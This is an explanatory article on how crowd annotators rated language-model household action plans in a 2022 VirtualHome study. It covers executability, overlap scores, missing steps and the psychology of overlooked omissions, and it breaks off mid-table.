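# Human judgement of machine-written action plans: overlooked missing steps and inflated correctness scores

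## How are machine-written action plans tested?

An action plan is an ordered list of steps for accomplishing a given task, such as making breakfast or putting away the groceries. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can write a plan for almost any everyday task. The executor, which carries out the plan, can be a person, a robot, a simulated character or a software agent. To test how well a model plans, researchers often show its plans to annotators, people recruited as judges, and ask whether each plan would get the task done.

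Huang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022) noticed in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* that human annotators judging machine-written plans sometimes approved ones that left out necessary steps or merely reworded the task, which made some weak models look better than they were. Seeing what the annotators missed requires a stricter definition of a working plan, which comes from a part of AI research much older than language models.

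### Valid plans

Since the early 1970s, researchers in automated planning have described the world as a state, the set of facts that are true at a given moment. An action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before an agent can take the action, and effects, the changes it makes to the state. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) divides effects in the usual way, into facts the action adds and facts it deletes. For example, "open fridge" requires the agent to be at the fridge and the fridge to be closed. It deletes "the fridge is closed" and adds "the fridge is open".

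A plan is valid if the executor can carry it out from the initial state and every goal holds at the end, which is the definition in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026). In symbols, let $s_0$ be the initial state. Action $a_t$ can go ahead only if $pre(a_t) \subseteq s_{t-1}$, and it then produces the state

$$s_t = (s_{t-1} \setminus del(a_t)) \cup add(a_t).$$

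The plan $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is valid for a goal $G$ if every action can go ahead when its turn comes and $G \subseteq s_n$.

A program can check a plan mechanically. The verifier in *LexiCon* (2025), a planning benchmark, simulates the actions one at a time and returns "invalid" at the first one that cannot be carried out. If it reaches the end of the plan, it checks whether the goal has been met.

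Suppose an agent is asked to "get a glass of milk", a task worded much like one of the 88 in the 2022 study. The agent starts in the kitchen with empty hands, the milk is in a closed fridge, and an empty glass is on the counter. The goal is for the glass to contain milk. The preconditions below are simplified from those for a virtual household in *ViPlan* (2025), another benchmark.

| Step | What must hold first | State after the step |
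|---|---|---|
| 1. Walk to fridge | Nothing special | Agent at fridge, fridge closed, milk out of reach |
| 2. Open fridge | Agent at fridge, fridge closed | Fridge open, milk within reach |
| 3. Grab milk | Milk within reach, one hand free | Agent holding milk |
| 4. Walk to glass | Nothing special | Agent beside glass, holding milk |
| 5. Pour milk into glass | Agent beside glass, holding milk | Glass contains milk |

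Without step 2, the fridge is still closed after "walk to fridge" and the milk is out of reach, so "grab milk" has an unmet precondition and a strict checker stops there. A more lenient executor that skipped the impossible step and continued would also fail, because it would reach the glass with nothing to pour.

Whether the four-step plan is missing a step depends on where the agent starts and who carries out the plan. If the fridge is already open, the plan is valid. If it is closed, a person given the plan would simply open it. *Structured Self-Consistency* (Xu, Huang and Zhang, 2026) describes opening a container before taking something out of it as a precondition that "humans take for granted" but that a plan for a simulated agent has to spell out.

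### VirtualHome

The milk task comes from *VirtualHome* (Puig, Ra and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a collection of household tasks and a simulator of furnished homes. Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk were first asked to think of a common household activity and describe it in ordinary language. Workers then turned the descriptions into programs by joining blocks in an interface adapted from Scratch, MIT's tool for teaching children to code. Each block holds one simple action and the objects it involves. A program for watching television has five steps: walk to the television, switch it on, walk to the sofa, sit on the sofa, and watch the television.

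The programs were for robots, so the instructions required every step, including those the description had left out, though workers who later checked a sample found that some programs still lacked steps. One description of the milk task mentions taking the milk from the refrigerator before it mentions opening anything. The program that the team's own model produced from that description does include the missing step: the simulated agent opens the fridge with its left hand because its right hand is already full.

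The finished dataset holds 2,821 programs, which average 11.6 steps and use 75 actions and 308 objects between them. Researchers still use it, and in 2026 Xu and colleagues tested two small language models on 338 task instances from VirtualHome.

The simulator tracks state much as the milk table does. It stores each home as a graph, with a node for every object and edges for relations between objects. According to the VirtualHome dataset notes, a set of rules infers the preconditions of human-written programs. For example, a program that begins with "open fridge" implies that the fridge starts closed. The software then arranges the home to meet these preconditions before running the program, which matters when interpreting scores.

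### Executability

The most direct way to test a plan in a simulator is to check whether it runs. Huang and colleagues call this executability. They require that the software can parse the plan, meaning that the plan uses only actions and objects available in the environment, and that each step's preconditions are met.

A low executability score may reflect missing steps or only wording. "Microwave the chocolate milk" is a sensible instruction, but VirtualHome cannot map it to any action and object it has, and "open TV" fails where "switch on TV" would pass. Some checkers reduce the wording problem. *LexiCon*'s verifier, for example, replaces an action it cannot match with the most similarly spelled action in its list. The score also depends on how many actions the simulator supports. In 2018 VirtualHome supported only the 12 most frequent actions, and most of the crowd-written programs would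 not run in it, so Puig and colleagues reported no executability figure for them. In the 2022 study, with 42 actions available, human-written programs counted as 100% executable.

Researchers also calculate executability in different ways. *STEP* (Gramopadhye, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026), a study of robot assembly, cuts a plan off at its first failed action and reports the percentage of actions that passed. By that rule, the milk plan without "open fridge" is 25% executable because one of its four steps succeeds, but it would score zero under a rule that counts only whole plans.

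A larger problem is that executability doesn't measure whether a plan does the task. Huang and colleagues note that a program telling the agent to wander around the house is highly executable and mostly incorrect. Puig and colleagues had earlier found an extreme case with a baseline that picked existing programs at random, regardless of the task description. Those programs were 100% executable, because they came from a set that already ran in the simulator, while the team's best model scored 39.8%. Puig and colleagues also remark that "an empty program is always executable". A shorter plan has fewer chances to fail, so leaving out a whole stretch of a task can raise the score, even though leaving out only the step that opens the fridge lowers it.

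A second check, on the goal, repairs this where a goal is available. *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026) sorts every plan into one of three groups: illegal, legal without reaching the goal, and completed. If $R$ is the share of plans that are legal throughout and $Q$ is the share of those legal plans that reach the goal, the share of completed plans is

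$$C = R \times Q.$$

The wandering agent has $R = 1$ and $Q = 0$, so it completes nothing. Real models also produce plans that run without reaching the goal. In *Embodied Agent Interface*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) wrote explicit goals for a set of VirtualHome tasks. In their tests, action sequences from GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, ran without error 40.7% of the time and reached the goal 24.9% of the time. For the stronger GPT-4o, the figures were 81.3% and 71.5%.

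### Overlap with a human-written program

When a task has no written goal, researchers can compare a plan with a reference plan that they know or assume works. They usually measure the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of steps that appears in both plans in the same order, with gaps allowed. Puig and colleagues divide the length of the LCS by the length of the longer plan to get a score between 0 and 1.

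For the task "Go to sleep", a human-written program in VirtualHome has seven steps: walk to bedroom, walk to bed, find bed, turn to bed, look at bed, sit on bed, sleep. Huang and colleagues print a GPT-3 plan, converted to the simulator's vocabulary, that has four: walk to bedroom, walk to bed, lie on bed, sleep. The two share three steps in the same order, "walk to bedroom", "walk to bed" and "sleep", so the score is 3/7, or about 0.43. Yet it is hard to see what is wrong with the machine's plan, apart from having "lie on bed" where the human program has "sit on bed".

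The milk example shows how badly the measure can handle omissions. Take the five-step plan as the reference and compare four candidates with it.

| Plan | Can every step go ahead? | Goal reached? | Overlap with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five-step plan itself | Yes | Yes | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| The same plan without "open fridge" | No | No | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| Walk to glass, grab glass, walk to fridge, open fridge, grab milk, pour milk into glass | Yes | Yes | 4/6 = 0.67 |
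| Walk to bedroom, walk to kitchen, walk to bedroom | Yes | No | 0/5 = 0.00 |

The plan that fails at the fridge door scores higher than a plan that works because LCS counts a missing step as just another difference, even when later steps depend on it. The wandering agent's plan does score poorly on LCS, though not on executability.

Human-written programs for the same household task tend to score below even 0.67 against each other, because people do these tasks in many ways. When Huang and colleagues compared such programs, the highest overlap they found was 0.489. Puig and colleagues report averages of 0.40 for "watch TV", 0.26 for "make coffee" and 0.04 for "clean". Most of the tasks in the 2022 study had only one human-written program to compare with, so a good plan that did the task differently had nothing to match.

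Some evidence links overlap to quality. Puig and colleagues had crowd workers watch the simulated agent perform 40 generated programs and rate the results, and the ratings broadly rose with the LCS score. But those programs all scored between 0.5 and 1, while no method in the 2022 study averaged above 0.35. Huang and colleagues call LCS only a proxy for human evaluation, which seems right.

Overlap remains popular because it is quick to compute and needs no simulator. *HELP* (2025), a household planning system, uses it and avoids execution-based scores on the ground that simulator physics or a robot arm's errors can make a good plan fail. That is a fair objection to execution-based scores, but overlap can still favour the method whose plans work less well. In Gramopadhye and colleagues' assembly experiments, with half of each task already done, an older method scored higher than theirs on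 overlap (44% against 39%) but lower on executability (66% against 85%), and it left the blocks further from the intended structure.

### Why researchers ask people

In the assembly experiments, operators built one of eight known structures, so software could compare the final arrangement of the blocks with the right one. Household tasks often can't be checked this way. The tasks in the 2022 study include "Entertain", "Decorate it" and "Feed me". One human-written program for "Entertain" has the agent sit on the couch and drink a glass of wine, but no particular arrangement of the house at the end would show that the task had been done.

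Huang and colleagues considered comparing the final state of the home after a machine-written plan with its final state after a human-written one. They rejected the idea because it requires a fixed starting state for each task, which does not suit tasks this open-ended. Some activities, such as "pet the cat", leave no change in the home to compare. When Li and colleagues wrote goals for their VirtualHome tasks, 162 of the 801 goals were actions that the agent must perform rather than conditions that must hold at the end.

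Automatic checking can cover many household tasks, provided someone decides in advance what counts as completing them. *SCOPE* (Zhan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses two checks in the VirtualHome simulator. A validator first flags unmet preconditions and unfinished goals, and the agent then carries out the plan. A plan that passes the validator can still fail when the agent carries it out, because the validator's description of the home may omit a relevant fact, such as that the agent cannot grasp a certain object.

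For everything else, researchers fall back on human judgement. Huang and colleagues showed annotators a task and a list of steps, and asked for a yes or a no on whether the steps complete the task. The correctness rate is the share of yes answers:

$$\text{correctness rate} = \frac{\text{verdicts that the plan accomplishes the task}}{\text{all verdicts}}.$$

With 10 annotators and 88 tasks, each method received 880 verdicts. People can recognise a good plan that doesn't resemble any reference plan, can forgive odd wording, and immediately reject a plan that has the agent wander aimlessly. But the score depends on what they happen to notice and on who or what they imagine carrying out the plan.

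Suppose seven of ten annotators judge the milk plan correct even though it lacks the step "open fridge". Its correctness rate is 70%, but in a simulated kitchen with the fridge closed, it fails at its second step. Some of the seven may have pictured a person, who would open the door without being told, while others may have pictured a robot and overlooked the missing step, but the rate counts all their answers equally.

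## What did annotators overlook in the 2022 household-plan study?

The seven approvals of the faulty milk plan are invented, but Huang and colleagues did see annotators accept faulty plans, which were written by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Those plans left out steps so obvious that people seldom mention them. The paper discusses this only briefly. It is mainly about whether language models have learned enough everyday knowledge from text to break a household task into steps that a simulated agent can follow.

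### How the study worked

Each prompt gave one example of a household task and its plan, followed by the name of a new task. The model continued the text by writing steps for the new task. The language models got no extra training in writing these plans, except for one comparison model.

These freely written steps often fail to match the simulator's vocabulary, so Huang and colleagues also tested a translated version of their method. A second, smaller language model compares each new step with the list of actions the simulator supports and picks the action closest in meaning. That action replaces the original step in the prompt, and the planning model then writes the next step from the updated prompt.

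Huang and colleagues recruited ten annotators for each method from Amazon Mechanical Turk and included human-written VirtualHome programs among the machine-written plans for comparison. They shuffled the plans and hid their sources so that annotators couldn't favour a plan for having a human author or mark one down for coming from a small model. Hiding the sources doesn't help if annotators tend to overlook missing steps, because that tendency favours whichever model leaves out the most steps.

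### The wording of the questionnaire

In the questionnaire, which is printed in an appendix, Huang and colleagues asked annotators whether the steps could complete the task "in any reasonable scenario". They warned that restating the task does not count as completing it, told annotators that there is no correct answer, and asked for their first intuitions. Each of these instructions could have affected the verdicts.

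The word "any" has two readings. Let $R$ be the set of reasonable scenarios, each with its own starting state and its own executor. A lenient annotator says yes if the plan works in at least one of them, and a strict annotator says yes only if it works in all of them:

$$\text{lenient: } \exists\, r \in R \text{ such that the plan works in } r \qquad\qquad \text{strict: the plan works in } r \text{ for all } r \in R.$$

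Neither reading distinguishes the full milk plan from the version without "open fridge". On the lenient reading both pass, since the shorter plan works whenever the fridge is already open, so approving it may not be a mistake. On the strict reading both fail if the executor does exactly what the plan says. The shorter plan fails when the fridge is closed, and the full plan fails when the fridge is already open, because "open fridge" requires a closed one. To tell the plans apart, an annotator has to assume that the fridge starts closed and that the agent does only what it is told, and the phrase doesn't specify either assumption.

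The warning about restated tasks should instead have made annotators more likely to reject plans that only restated the task. It suggests that the researchers expected this problem. Annotators who accepted a restated task despite the warning may have forgotten it, or may not have recognised the rewording as a restatement. The warning also doesn't cover plans that break the task into steps but leave one out.

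Telling people that there is no correct answer makes it easier for them to answer honestly, but it also lets each of them set a personal standard. The standards do seem to have varied a great deal. For every correctness rate, Huang and colleagues report a standard error across the ten annotators, which is the standard deviation of the annotators' individual approval rates divided by $\sqrt{10}$. For the plans of GPT-Neo 2.7B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, the average approval rate was 65.29% and the standard error was 9.08 percentage points. The standard deviation between annotators was therefore about

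$$9.08 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 29 \text{ percentage points}.$$

If all the annotators had applied the same standard, and each had given 88 independent answers with a 65% chance of yes, the standard deviation of their shares of yes answers would have been about 5 points. So some annotators approved far more of GPT-Neo's plans than others did. The instruction may explain little of this difference, since people also differ in how carefully they read and in what they know about robots.

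Asking annotators for their first intuitions probably had the most effect on whether they noticed missing steps. To find the gap in the milk plan, a reader has to keep track of the fridge and notice, at "grab milk", that nobody has opened it. A quick reader can miss this because the fridge, milk and glass appear in a sensible order. But every annotator got the same instructions, so we can't tell from the study how many more gaps they would have found by reading more slowly.

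The questionnaire asked for a quick, tolerant opinion, which was reasonable for its original purpose of studying whether models know roughly how people do household tasks. It is much less suitable for checking that a plan contains every step a robot needs.

### The scores

The numbers after the models' names give their size in parameters, the values a model learns in training, so "2.7B" means 2.7 billion. All of these models are now long out of date.

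| Source of the plans | Correctness rate (standard error) | Executability | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 1.5B | 29.25% (5.28) | 39.40% | 4.24 |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 65.29% (9.08) | 29.92% | Not reported |
| GPT-3 13B | 49.44% (8.14) | 25.87% | Not reported |
| GPT-3 175B | 77.86% (6.42) | 7.79% | 9.7 |
| GPT-3 175B, translated | 66.13% (8.38) | 73.05% | 7.36 |
| Human | 70.05% (5.44) | 100% | 9.66 |

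The largest GPT-3 model scored higher than the human writers, though not by enough to show that its plans were better. The gap is 7.8 points, with a standard error of about 8.4 points if the two sets of verdicts are independent. The model's executability was far lower than its correctness, at 7.79%, but much of the problem was wording that didn't match the simulator's list of actions. Translating the steps into listed actions raised executability to 73.05%. It also lowered correctness by nearly 12 points, possibly because the closest listed action doesn't always mean the same thing as the original step. *CAPE* (Raman, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) later reported a correctness rate of only 38.15% for the same planning method, using other tasks and a different rating procedure.

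Annotators rejected the human programs about 30% of the time, a surprisingly high rate for the standard against which other programs were compared. One reason may be that some of the human programs were incomplete. When Puig and colleagues built the VirtualHome collection, they asked five crowd workers to look for gaps in 100 of the programs. The workers judged that 64% were complete, 28% lacked minor steps, such as walking to a chair before sitting on it, and 8% lacked crucial steps, such as filling a glass before drinking from it. The real share of incomplete programs could be higher, because the check depended on crowd workers noticing what was missing. The human programs' 100% executability doesn't prove they were complete either, because VirtualHome arranges the home to suit each one.

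Another possible reason is that the human programs read awkwardly. Their writers had to use the simulator's fixed list of actions, so the program for "Go to sleep" tells the agent to find the bed, turn to it and look at it before sitting down. GPT-3 was writing freely and could describe the same task in ordinary English. An annotator going on first impressions might well prefer the more natural wording.

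Huang and colleagues also use a stricter score that combines the two measures, counting a plan only if it is executable and at least 70% of annotators (seven out of ten) approve it. Low executability limits this score for GPT-3 175B's untranslated plans, however convincing readers find them.

The stricter score also excludes plans with some of the omissions that annotators overlook. The milk plan without "open fridge" would not count even if seven annotators accepted it. But the simulator only detects an omission that makes a later step impossible. A plan for "Go to sleep" that ends when the agent reaches the bed violates no precondition, so it would count if seven annotators accepted it.

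The 70% cut-off also discards information. All the human programs run, so their stricter score is the share of programs with seven or more approvals. That share is hard to infer from the average approval rate of 70.05%. An average of 70% could come from every program having seven approvals, in which case all of them would count, or from a quarter having ten and the rest six, in which case only a quarter would count.

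### GPT-2's two ways of failing

Huang and colleagues give "Go to sleep" as an example of a restated task. GPT-2's plan for it was "Go to bed". The two phrases mean nearly the same thing in everyday English, but as an instruction for an agent, "go to bed" means at most walking to the bed. GPT-3's plan for the same task then has the agent lie down and sleep. GPT-2's plan lacks those steps, so it both restates the task and leaves part of it out.

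That makes it different from the milk plan, where a step is missing between two others. An annotator who approves "Go to bed" has accepted a phrase for the whole activity instead of instructions for doing it, which the questionnaire's warning was meant to prevent. Huang and colleagues mention both kinds of approval but don't say how common either was.

GPT-2 also often repeated the plan from the worked example in its prompt instead of producing one for the new task. If the example is the VirtualHome program for watching television and the new task is "Go to sleep", a model that copies the example sends the agent to switch on the television and sit on the sofa. Like the programs that the baseline of Puig and colleagues picked at random, those steps run well in the simulator but don't accomplish the task.

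Copying helps explain why GPT-2 has the highest executability of any untranslated model in the table, even though it is by far the weakest of the four models on correctness. Copying should not have raised GPT-2's correctness rate, since annotators can easily see that a plan for watching television is not a plan for going to sleep. If anything, it lowered the rate, because each copied plan replaced one that some annotators might have approved.

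GPT-2's executability and correctness scores therefore both overstated its ability, the first because the model copied plans that ran and the second because annotators accepted some plans that lacked necessary steps. Plan length isn't enough to distinguish these problems. GPT-2's plans averaged 4.24 steps, less than half the human average, but a plan that short could be a restated task, a real attempt with steps missing, or a copy of a short example.

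GPT-2 scored poorly even though, as Huang and colleagues noticed, annotators approved some inadequate plans. Its score of 29.25% was more than 20 points below that of GPT-3 13B, the next lowest in the table. If annotators had rejected every inadequate plan, GPT-2 would have fallen further behind, but it would have stayed last unless another model's score had dropped by much more than its own. The bias could matter more when comparing models with similar scores.

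### What the study did not measure

Annotators answered yes in 29.25% of their verdicts on GPT-2's plans, or roughly 260 out of 880. Some of these approvals went to plans that lacked necessary steps, but Huang and colleagues don't count them, and their published remark would fit five such approvals as well as a hundred. They also don't have experts label each plan as adequate or inadequate, so readers can't calculate a false acceptance rate, the share of inadequate plans that annotators approve.

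The simulator's results can't replace expert labels, because executability also depends on vocabulary and doesn't show whether a plan accomplishes the task. Even with the annotators' verdicts and the simulator result for every plan, someone would still have to read the plans to identify mistaken approvals.

Later papers include missing steps in their error categories. *Robobench* (2025), a set of tests for models that plan for robots, lists them as a type of execution error and gives the example of a plan that fails because it never has the robot pick up the object. *STEP Planner* (2025), which tests a household planner in VirtualHome, groups extra and missing steps in one category, which was the planner's main source of error. GPT-2 is evidently not the only model that leaves out steps, but neither result shows whether people notice when a step is missing.

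The 2022 study did not count missing steps, and *VerifyLLM* (2025) comes closest to doing so. It uses the VirtualHome data from that study and counts the required actions that appear in a reference plan but not in the generated one. However, it is hard to decide which actions are required. If every step of the human program for "Go to sleep" is required, GPT-3's four-step plan is missing four actions, though a person would consider the plan complete.

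The study also does not establish why annotators approved the plans. They may have read too fast, imagined a person carrying out the plan, or interpreted "any reasonable scenario" leniently. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have needed to give different groups different instructions, or at least ask annotators for their reasons. They did neither, which is understandable because the paper was about whether language models can plan.

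Little is known about the size of the bias, so it is unclear whether it explains why GPT-Neo 2.7B beat GPT-3 13B by almost 16 points despite being about a fifth of its size. For overlooked omissions to account for the gap, GPT-Neo's plans would need to have lacked more necessary steps, and annotators would need to have approved them anyway. Huang and colleagues report neither omissions nor plan lengths for the two models.

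If the two sets of verdicts are independent, the standard error of the gap between the models is about 12 points, so a 16-point gap could easily come from which ten people happened to answer. If the difference is real, training data is at least as plausible a cause as inattentive annotators. Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on computer code, also beat GPT-3 13B, scoring 63.08% with only 2.5 billion parameters. GPT-Neo's training text included a good deal of code as well, and training on code may help a model write instructions in order.

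## Is a plan wrong if it leaves out the obvious?

The annotators who approved GPT-2's plans may have applied a sensible standard. A person told "go to bed" knows to lie down and try to sleep, and a person told to get milk from a closed fridge opens the door. If the annotators imagined a person carrying out the plans, the steps that GPT-2 left out did not need to be stated.

Huang and colleagues give this objection some support. When they define their measures, they say that instructions people write in ordinary language are likely to be correct, even though such instructions may lack common-sense steps such as opening the fridge. By that standard, the milk plan without "open fridge" is correct, and the executability score should reflect the missing step. Later in the paper, however, they treat approvals of plans without common-sense steps as a reason to distrust the correctness rate, so an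 annotator who followed the earlier standard could look careless.

### What people leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice gave the best-known account of why people leave things out. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that conversation is usually cooperative and that cooperative speakers follow a maxim of quantity, saying as much as the exchange requires and no more. He compared this to helping someone mend a car, where a person who needs four screws expects to be handed four, not two or six. Grice stated his maxims for exchanges of information but added that they should also cover directing what other people do. By the maxim of quantity, telling an adult who wants milk to "open the fridge" is giving more instruction than they need.

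Research on instructions also supports leaving out obvious steps. Young (1997), in *Less is more*, observed that even the simplest plans inside planning software hold more detail than the descriptions people typically use. In *Cooperative Plan Identification*, Young (1999) tested a program that writes concise descriptions of plans. People who followed its descriptions made fewer errors and achieved more of their goals than people who followed descriptions produced by other methods. This is not evidence for leaving out steps in general, because a concise description can still include every step its reader could not have guessed.

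Grice himself had doubts about the "no more" half of the maxim, since extra information may do no harm beyond wasting time. The experiments in *Do speakers and listeners observe the Gricean Maxim of Quantity?* support his doubts. Speakers gave more detail than they needed almost a third of the time, and listeners did not rate the longer descriptions as worse. Those descriptions were of objects, but if people judge plans similarly, annotators would approve the milk plan with or without "open fridge", and the correctness rate would not reflect the difference.

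The "as much as required" half counts against plans that only restate the task, because someone who asks how to do a task already knows what it is called, and repeating the name in other words tells them almost nothing. If a plan counted as correct whenever a person would know what to do, "get a glass of milk" would be a correct plan for getting a glass of milk, and a model that repeated every task back would score close to 100%. So the objection is much stronger for the missing fridge step than for "Go to bed".

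### Complete for whom?

How much a plan has to contain depends on what the person or machine carrying it out will add. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) distinguish two ways of using a plan. A computer runs it as a program, performing only the listed steps, while a person treats it as a communication and works out what it means in the situation at hand.

Agre and Chapman give the example of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to a subway station about three blocks away. The directions tell the walker to cross Essex Street, which has no sign near that corner. They don't mention a fence that forces a short detour, or another avenue that the walker has to cross. Three people who didn't know the area followed them without difficulty. Agre and Chapman suspect that every plan relies on more shared understanding than anyone could write down. If so, it only makes sense to call an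 everyday plan complete for a particular person or machine carrying it out.

The earlier definition of a valid plan needs only a small change to allow for this. Let $f_E(\pi, s_0)$ be the sequence of actions that executor $E$ actually performs when given plan $\pi$ in the starting state $s_0$, including any actions it adds or skips. Then

$$\pi \text{ is complete for } E \text{ from } s_0 \iff f_E(\pi, s_0) \text{ is valid for the goal } G.$$

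A literal executor does exactly what the plan says, so $f_E(\pi, s_0) = \pi$ and the definition is the same as before. A person opens the fridge if it is closed and ignores an instruction to open it if it is already open.

| Executor and starting state | Milk plan without "open fridge" | Milk plan with "open fridge" |
|---|---|---|
| Person, fridge open | Works | Works |
| Person, fridge closed | Works | Works |
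| Literal agent, fridge open | Works | Fails, because the fridge is not closed |
| Literal agent, fridge closed | Fails | Works |

Approving the shorter plan is a mistake in only one of the four cases.

In *Walk the Talk*, MacMahon, Stankiewicz and Kuipers (2006) measured how much it matters who or what carries out a set of instructions. Six people wrote directions for routes through virtual buildings, and 36 others tried to follow them and rated their quality from 1 to 6. A program called MARCO then tried to follow the same 682 sets of directions. The full version inferred turns and walks that the text didn't state, while a restricted version performed only the stated ones.

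| Who followed the directions | Reached the goal, all directions | Reached the goal, directions rated above 5 |
|---|---|---|
| People | 69% | 85% |
| MARCO, adding unstated actions | 61% | 84% |
| MARCO, stated actions only | 28% | 46% |

The directions were identical in each row, so the large drop in the last row comes from the executor. People gave their highest ratings to directions that got a literal follower to its destination less than half the time. This was reasonable, because the directions worked well for people. But these were routes written by people who had explored the buildings, and a person who leaves out a turn usually knows that it is there. When a model leaves out "open fridge", the omission could be a shortcut or a mistake, and a reader can't tell which from the plan alone.

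The same study shows that the number of actions an instruction leaves out depends on the follower's starting state. Given "Take the blue path to the chair", a follower already facing along the blue path, with the chair ahead, only has to walk, so no action is missing. If the path runs off to one side, the follower has to turn first, so one is missing. If the path is some way off, the follower has to walk to it and then turn, so two are missing.

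### Instructions for a friend and programs for a robot

Puig and colleagues built VirtualHome around this difference. Crowd workers described household activities as they would to a friend, whereas the programs were meant for a robot. Puig and colleagues give the example of telling a person to "Switch on the television, and watch it from the sofa," and point out that this leaves out picking up the remote control and sitting on the sofa.

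The researchers' own program for the task includes sitting down but not using the remote control, because the agent walks to the television and switches it on there. Both methods work, so even a step that researchers cite as obvious can be unnecessary if the executor does the task another way.

A robot program doesn't contain literally every step either. Huang and colleagues assume that a separate controller turns "grab cup" into movements of an arm and hand. Without that controller, a robot could not carry out "grab cup" any more than it could carry out "make breakfast".

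The completeness check on VirtualHome's programs, which put 64% of them down as complete, 28% as lacking minor steps and 8% as lacking crucial ones, shows what this means for scores. A yes-or-no question has no place for the middle group. If every annotator rejected programs with minor gaps, 64% of the verdicts would be yes, and if every annotator accepted them, 92% would be. In general, if a share $\lambda$ of annotators tolerates minor gaps and everyone rejects crucial ones,

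$$\text{correctness rate} = 64\% + 28\% \times \lambda.$$

The human-written programs in the 2022 study scored 70.05%, which would fit a $\lambda$ of about 0.22. This fit is weak evidence for that value, because the two studies used different samples of programs and annotators may have rejected some for awkward wording. The formula mainly shows that the same programs' scores can vary by up to 28 points without anyone misreading a step.

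The stricter score in the 2022 study, which requires approval from seven of ten annotators, is even more sensitive to how many annotators tolerate minor gaps. If six do, each program in the middle group gets six approvals and fails, so 64% of programs pass. If seven do, the middle group passes too, and the score rises to 92%. Huang and colleagues report that 58 of the 88 human-written programs (65.91%) passed.

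Both calculations assume the middle group is 28 particular programs. But Puig and colleagues don't explain how they combined the five ratings of each program. If they pooled all 500 ratings, some of the 28% may come from programs that one worker called complete and another called slightly incomplete. That would mean the workers disagreed about what counts as complete even when they had a middle option.

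The label "minor" also reflects a human reader's judgement. A missing walk to a chair counted as minor, but an agent that can sit only when it is beside the chair would stop at that step.

### When is one step enough?

Hierarchical planning has long given researchers a way to describe how much detail a plan needs. A program starts with a coarse plan and breaks each step into smaller ones. Sacerdoti (1974) showed in *Planning in a Hierarchy of Abstraction Spaces* that working from coarse to fine made a planning program much better at solving problems. His next system, NOAH, which Sacerdoti (1975) described in *A Structure For Plans and Behavior*, starts with a one-step plan that amounts to "solve the given goal" and expands that step into more and more detailed actions.

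NOAH was designed to guide a person through a task, and it stored the plan at every level of detail. It could give an experienced user a few broad instructions and a novice many small ones, and add more detail if the user needed it. An annotator reading a fixed list of steps sees only one level of detail and has to guess who the list is for.

Let $A_E$ be the set of steps that executor $E$ can carry out without further instructions. The planner should keep breaking down any step that is not in $A_E$ and can stop when every remaining step is. For a person, "get a glass of milk" may already be in $A_E$. For the simulated agent, the planner has to expand both that step and "get the milk out of the fridge", but not "open fridge" or "grab milk".

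NOAH's first plan restates the task, which is an acceptable starting point. A restated task is an empty decomposition if the planner stops there and the executor can't yet perform the step. It is an adequate one-step plan if the step is in $A_E$, can be executed from the starting state and achieves the goal.

By this test, some of the 88 tasks in the 2022 study need only one step. One is "Walk to room", because VirtualHome supports walking to a named place. The plan "Walk to living room" merely restates the task, but the agent can carry it out, which completes the task. "Switch on lamp" is also a single supported action, though the agent has to be near the lamp first. The questionnaire includes a warning that restating a task does not complete it. This makes sense for "Go to sleep", but an annotator who applied it to "Walk to room" would reject a good plan.

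"Go to bed" fails the test for the simulated agent because it only gets the agent to the bedside. The plan "sleep" repeats the task's name more exactly, but it would be closer to adequate because "sleep" is a supported action and would be enough for an agent already lying in bed. A step's similarity to the task's name is therefore a poor guide to whether the step is an empty decomposition.

### Naming the executor

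To find out whether annotators made mistakes or merely interpreted an unclear question generously, researchers could ask again with three groups of annotators. The first would see the original question. The second would also be told that a person who knows the house will carry out the plan. The third would instead be told that a simulated agent will carry out each step exactly as written, that it can perform only the actions on a given list, and that the fridge is closed at the start.

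Suppose seven of ten annotators approve the milk plan without "open fridge" in the first group, nine in the second and two in the third. The two approvals in the third group are errors, because the plan can't work under the conditions those annotators were given. The drop from seven to two suggests that most of the annotators who approved the plan in the first group imagined a more capable executor or an open fridge. If six or seven annotators in the third group approved the plan, the unclear question would explain very few of the first group's approvals.

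Huang and colleagues decided against fixed starting states because the tasks were open-ended. That is less of an obstacle here, since the annotators need only one plausible starting state for each plan, even if others are possible.

Each group should also judge the full milk plan. If the third group rejects that too, the new wording has made its members more suspicious without making them more accurate. Approvals could also drop because mentioning a literal-minded agent strongly hints that readers should look for gaps. A fourth group, given the original question and told only to check each step carefully, would show how much of the drop came from closer reading.

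## Why do people fail to notice a missing step?

Some annotators in the 2022 study may have approved incomplete plans because they pictured a sensible person carrying them out. Others may not have noticed that anything was missing. Psychologists have found several reasons why people overlook omissions. Most of their experiments used stories, videos, diagrams or product descriptions, and a more recent one used text written by language models. None had people rate machine-written plans.

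Haste is an alternative to each of these explanations, because Huang and colleagues asked annotators for their first intuitions. But hurried readers should miss all sorts of faults, including a step that picks up juice instead of milk, and should catch more of them with more time. If people mostly miss absent steps, and still miss them when they read slowly, haste can't be the whole explanation.

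### Filling in a familiar routine

People know in detail how everyday activities go, and psychologists call this knowledge a script. Bower, Black and Turner (1979), in *Scripts in Memory for Text*, asked students to list about 20 actions for activities such as eating in a restaurant. The students largely agreed. Of the 730 restaurant actions they mentioned in total, only four came from just one person. They also wrote at a similar level of detail, mentioning that a customer eats soup but not that the customer picks up the spoon.

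The researchers then tested what happens when a story leaves out part of the routine. Eighteen students read 18 short stories, such as one about a visit to the doctor, each of which used only some of the actions in its script. After 20 minutes on another task, the students wrote down each story as exactly as they could. When they had read only one story based on a script, 19% of the actions they recalled were in the script but not in the story. When they had also read a second story from the same script, such as a visit to the dentist, the figure was 31%.

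Another 45 students rated test sentences from 1 (sure they had not read it) to 7 (sure they had).

| Stories read from the same script | Actions in the story | Unstated actions from the script | False actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5.46 | 3.91 | 1.71 |
| Two | 5.40 | 4.62 | 1.76 |
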